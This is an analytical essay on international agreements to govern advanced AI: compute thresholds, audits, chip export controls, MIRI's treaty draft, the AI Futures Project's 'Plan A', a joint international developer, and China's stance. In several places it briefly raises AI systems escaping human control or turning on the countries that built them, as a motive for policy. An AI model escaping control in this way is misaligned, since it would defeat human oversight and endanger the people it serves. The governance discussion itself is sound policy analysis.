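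Proposals differ on how much computation should trigger scrutiny of a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, which is 10,000 times as many. With a lower threshold, auditors are less likely to miss a dangerous model but have to examine far more harmless ones.

The auditors' tests may not show that a model is dangerous. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants tests whose results would be hard to dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

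Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer. But Britain's AI institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a strict version of this rule would work much like a pause.

Institutes may also get deep access only to models built in their own countries. China, which is outside the existing network of institutes, would then have to trust an American institute's evaluation of American models, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's evaluation of Chinese models.

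### Non-proliferation and export controls

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider non-proliferation the most feasible kind of agreement between many countries. A few powers would keep the technology from spreading, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to AI through online services. This is more feasible because leading states would keep their advantage, and because tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a rival's data centres.

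The United States has tried to get some of these benefits through chip export controls, without an agreement. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework that would have capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and made American cloud companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to make other countries depend on American technology before China could offer an alternative. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025 but kept other controls on China.

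Export controls seem to hold Chinese companies back. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that the companies are constrained by both chip controls and limited capital. He said Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents IFP's programme, argues that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage.

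A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down, and export controls do not require the leader to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in non-proliferation, which is enough only if the leaders' temptation to take risks eventually declines. That temptation did decline with nuclear weapons, but if each advance in AI makes the next risk more attractive, a small group of leaders can still cause a disaster.

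Export controls also tend to weaken. The Western committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc was replaced by a looser arrangement after the Cold War, because companies wanted to sell and the threat had faded. Controls are most useful alongside an agreement among the leading countries, since they reduce the number of other countries to monitor. When used instead of an agreement, they target China, whose consent any serious agreement would need. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum thinking behind them.

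### A verified pause

MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the 10^24 ceiling by early 2025, using about 4 × 10^24 operations for its R1 model. Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

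The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could let developers make progress despite the limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine a compute limit with little warning.

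The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a looser plan. In its scenario, the United States and China carry out "Plan A", which delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" and a deal among all the major powers. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's leader, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at systems better than top human experts. The slowdown would still transform society, and in the scenario only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37.

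Gan found that the time to respond to cheating shrinks as chips accumulate. Plan A's answer is that if the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began. But they would have to do so just when they trusted each other least, and each would want to keep its own data centres.

MIRI's draft and Plan A also differ over openness, which helps expose cheating by governments but makes misuse by everyone else more likely. The draft would restrict dangerous research, while Plan A would make AI companies publish almost everything about how they train models. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that openness could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The project replied that Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the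 public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

Political agreement may be harder to achieve than verification. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but that these concessions would probably make the plan unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

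Kokotajlo argues that the leading country has selfish reasons to accept an agreement, since its own AI could turn on it or a president could use AI to end democracy at home. He also suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because much of China's progress builds on American work, slowing American companies would also slow China. This approach avoids bargaining over the first step, but it appeals only to leaders who already fear the technology. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, have dismissed that fear.

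### A single international developer

Several proposals would restrict the most advanced AI work to a joint institution. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, only a Multinational AGI Consortium could train models using more than 10^24 operations. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the idea of a joint institution to the American report behind the Baruch Plan. An international body might control the supply of advanced chips, share the benefits of its models and build a lead that discourages others from competing.

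Cheating would be easier to recognise than under a conditional treaty, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to decide whether the run was safe or what it was for.

A government or the institution's own staff could capture it. To guard against this, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving each major power a digital key, or putting the laboratory where any of those powers could destroy it with conventional weapons. Neither measure would help if somebody had already copied the models.

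A monopoly would also leave the technical problem unsolved. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values. A single developer could still lose control of its AI, even without rivals pressuring it to move quickly.

### What China and the middle powers want

China's official position fits some of these designs better than others. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing AI according to risk and keeping it under human control, which is compatible with a conditional treaty. It also opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, so Beijing would find it hard to endorse a non-proliferation club built on American export controls. The initiative supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations but does not offer to admit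 foreign inspectors.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Equipment that reported only whether a training run complied with an agreement might meet that objection, but it is still a prototype.

Lewis suspects that China might negotiate mainly to hamper the United States. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A compute ceiling could have a similar effect even if everyone negotiated honestly, because a country with few advanced chips would give up less.

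Some Chinese scholars have publicly supported firmer limits. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in Beijing in signing a statement on "red lines" for AI. It said that no system should help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs. Yao and Xue were not speaking for the Chinese government, but their support shows that the fear of losing control of AI is not limited to the West.

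China is also creating its own institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Two sets of institutions could make a single agreement harder to reach, although the United States and China could still negotiate directly.

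Many other governments worry more about being left without AI than about its dangers. According to Chatham House, countries in the Global South often prioritise access to computing and data over making their own rules. The same worry has made middle powers less keen on strict governance, and the European Union has shifted its attention from safety towards competitiveness.

An agreement would therefore have to offer these countries something. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on countries that refuse. Some middle powers could ask for more. The chip supply depends on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so tracking new chips would require those countries' cooperation.

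### The case that agreement is unlikely

Emery-Xu and colleagues find "no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology" that lacked a ready substitute. They examine three apparent exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons when nuclear weapons were a better substitute. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mostly prohibited things that armies did not expect to be useful. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once those defences began to look workable.

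The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is harder to fit to the claim, because it abolished useful weapons and allowed inspections. It does fit, though, because both superpowers kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. It also shows how broadly "substitute" can be defined. If a treaty capped the capability of new models, the AI that armies already had could be called a substitute too. The precedent is therefore strongest as an objection to limits on an AI that would give its owner a capability no existing weapon provides.

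Sceptics also doubt that Washington and Beijing would honour an agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to hold talks but sign nothing, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It argues that Japan's withdrawal left the other members with navies designed around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But Congress did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934, the year Japan gave notice, so the treaty was not the only constraint on the American navy. The lesson for AI is to keep the ability to resume development.

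Time may also be short. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about 25 months after November 2026. Treaties often take longer than that, but negotiators agreed on the text of the partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. They could move so quickly because nearly five years of earlier talks had clarified what each side could accept and verify. That is a good reason to prepare for an AI agreement before leaders want one.

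Another fear is that the powers needed to control AI would help governments control people. An authority that tracked chips and interviewed researchers could harass critics, and a state could use inspectors as spies, as the CIA did in Iraq. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, and propose narrow powers and shared oversight. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is likely soon, but if it is distant or impossible, the treaty would create intrusive powers for little benefit.

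### The case that agreement is possible

Proponents first point out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. The ozone treaty also involved few producers, but they had substitutes to sell, and AI companies have none. The group of leaders may also grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore start an agreement but could not sustain it alone.

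Inspectors can trace advanced chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Nuclear inspectors also rely on a scarce material, but the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Chips are therefore a good basis for an agreement lasting a few years, but a much weaker one for an agreement meant to last decades.

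The danger is also shared, since an AI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Survey results may not be enough to persuade leaders to act. Lewis credits the Cuban missile crisis with inspiring a generation of arms agreements, and Chatham House expects durable AI governance to emerge only when a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The missile crisis ended without a war, but an AI crisis severe enough to persuade governments might itself do great harm.

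Proponents often point out that enemies have cooperated before. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials from both countries planned together continuously while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that close cooperation does not require much trust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. An AI that might one day escape control is a less obvious danger, and many officials still think the other country is the greater threat.

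### How likely is an agreement?

Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say in the published version of their treaty that the political will for it does not yet exist. This pessimism is notable because people who have spent months designing an agreement might be expected to overrate its chances.

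Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than government policy. Finke cites surveys suggesting that many people in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI development, though there is little evidence from most other countries. People who support limits in a survey might also change their minds if a limit threatened their jobs or their country's lead in AI.

The 5 to 20 per cent estimate applies to one of the most demanding designs. Minimum rules are much more likely, since the United States and China have already agreed to an incident channel. A forecast for "an AI agreement" in general would combine these very different outcomes, so it could be correct even if no one slowed AI development.
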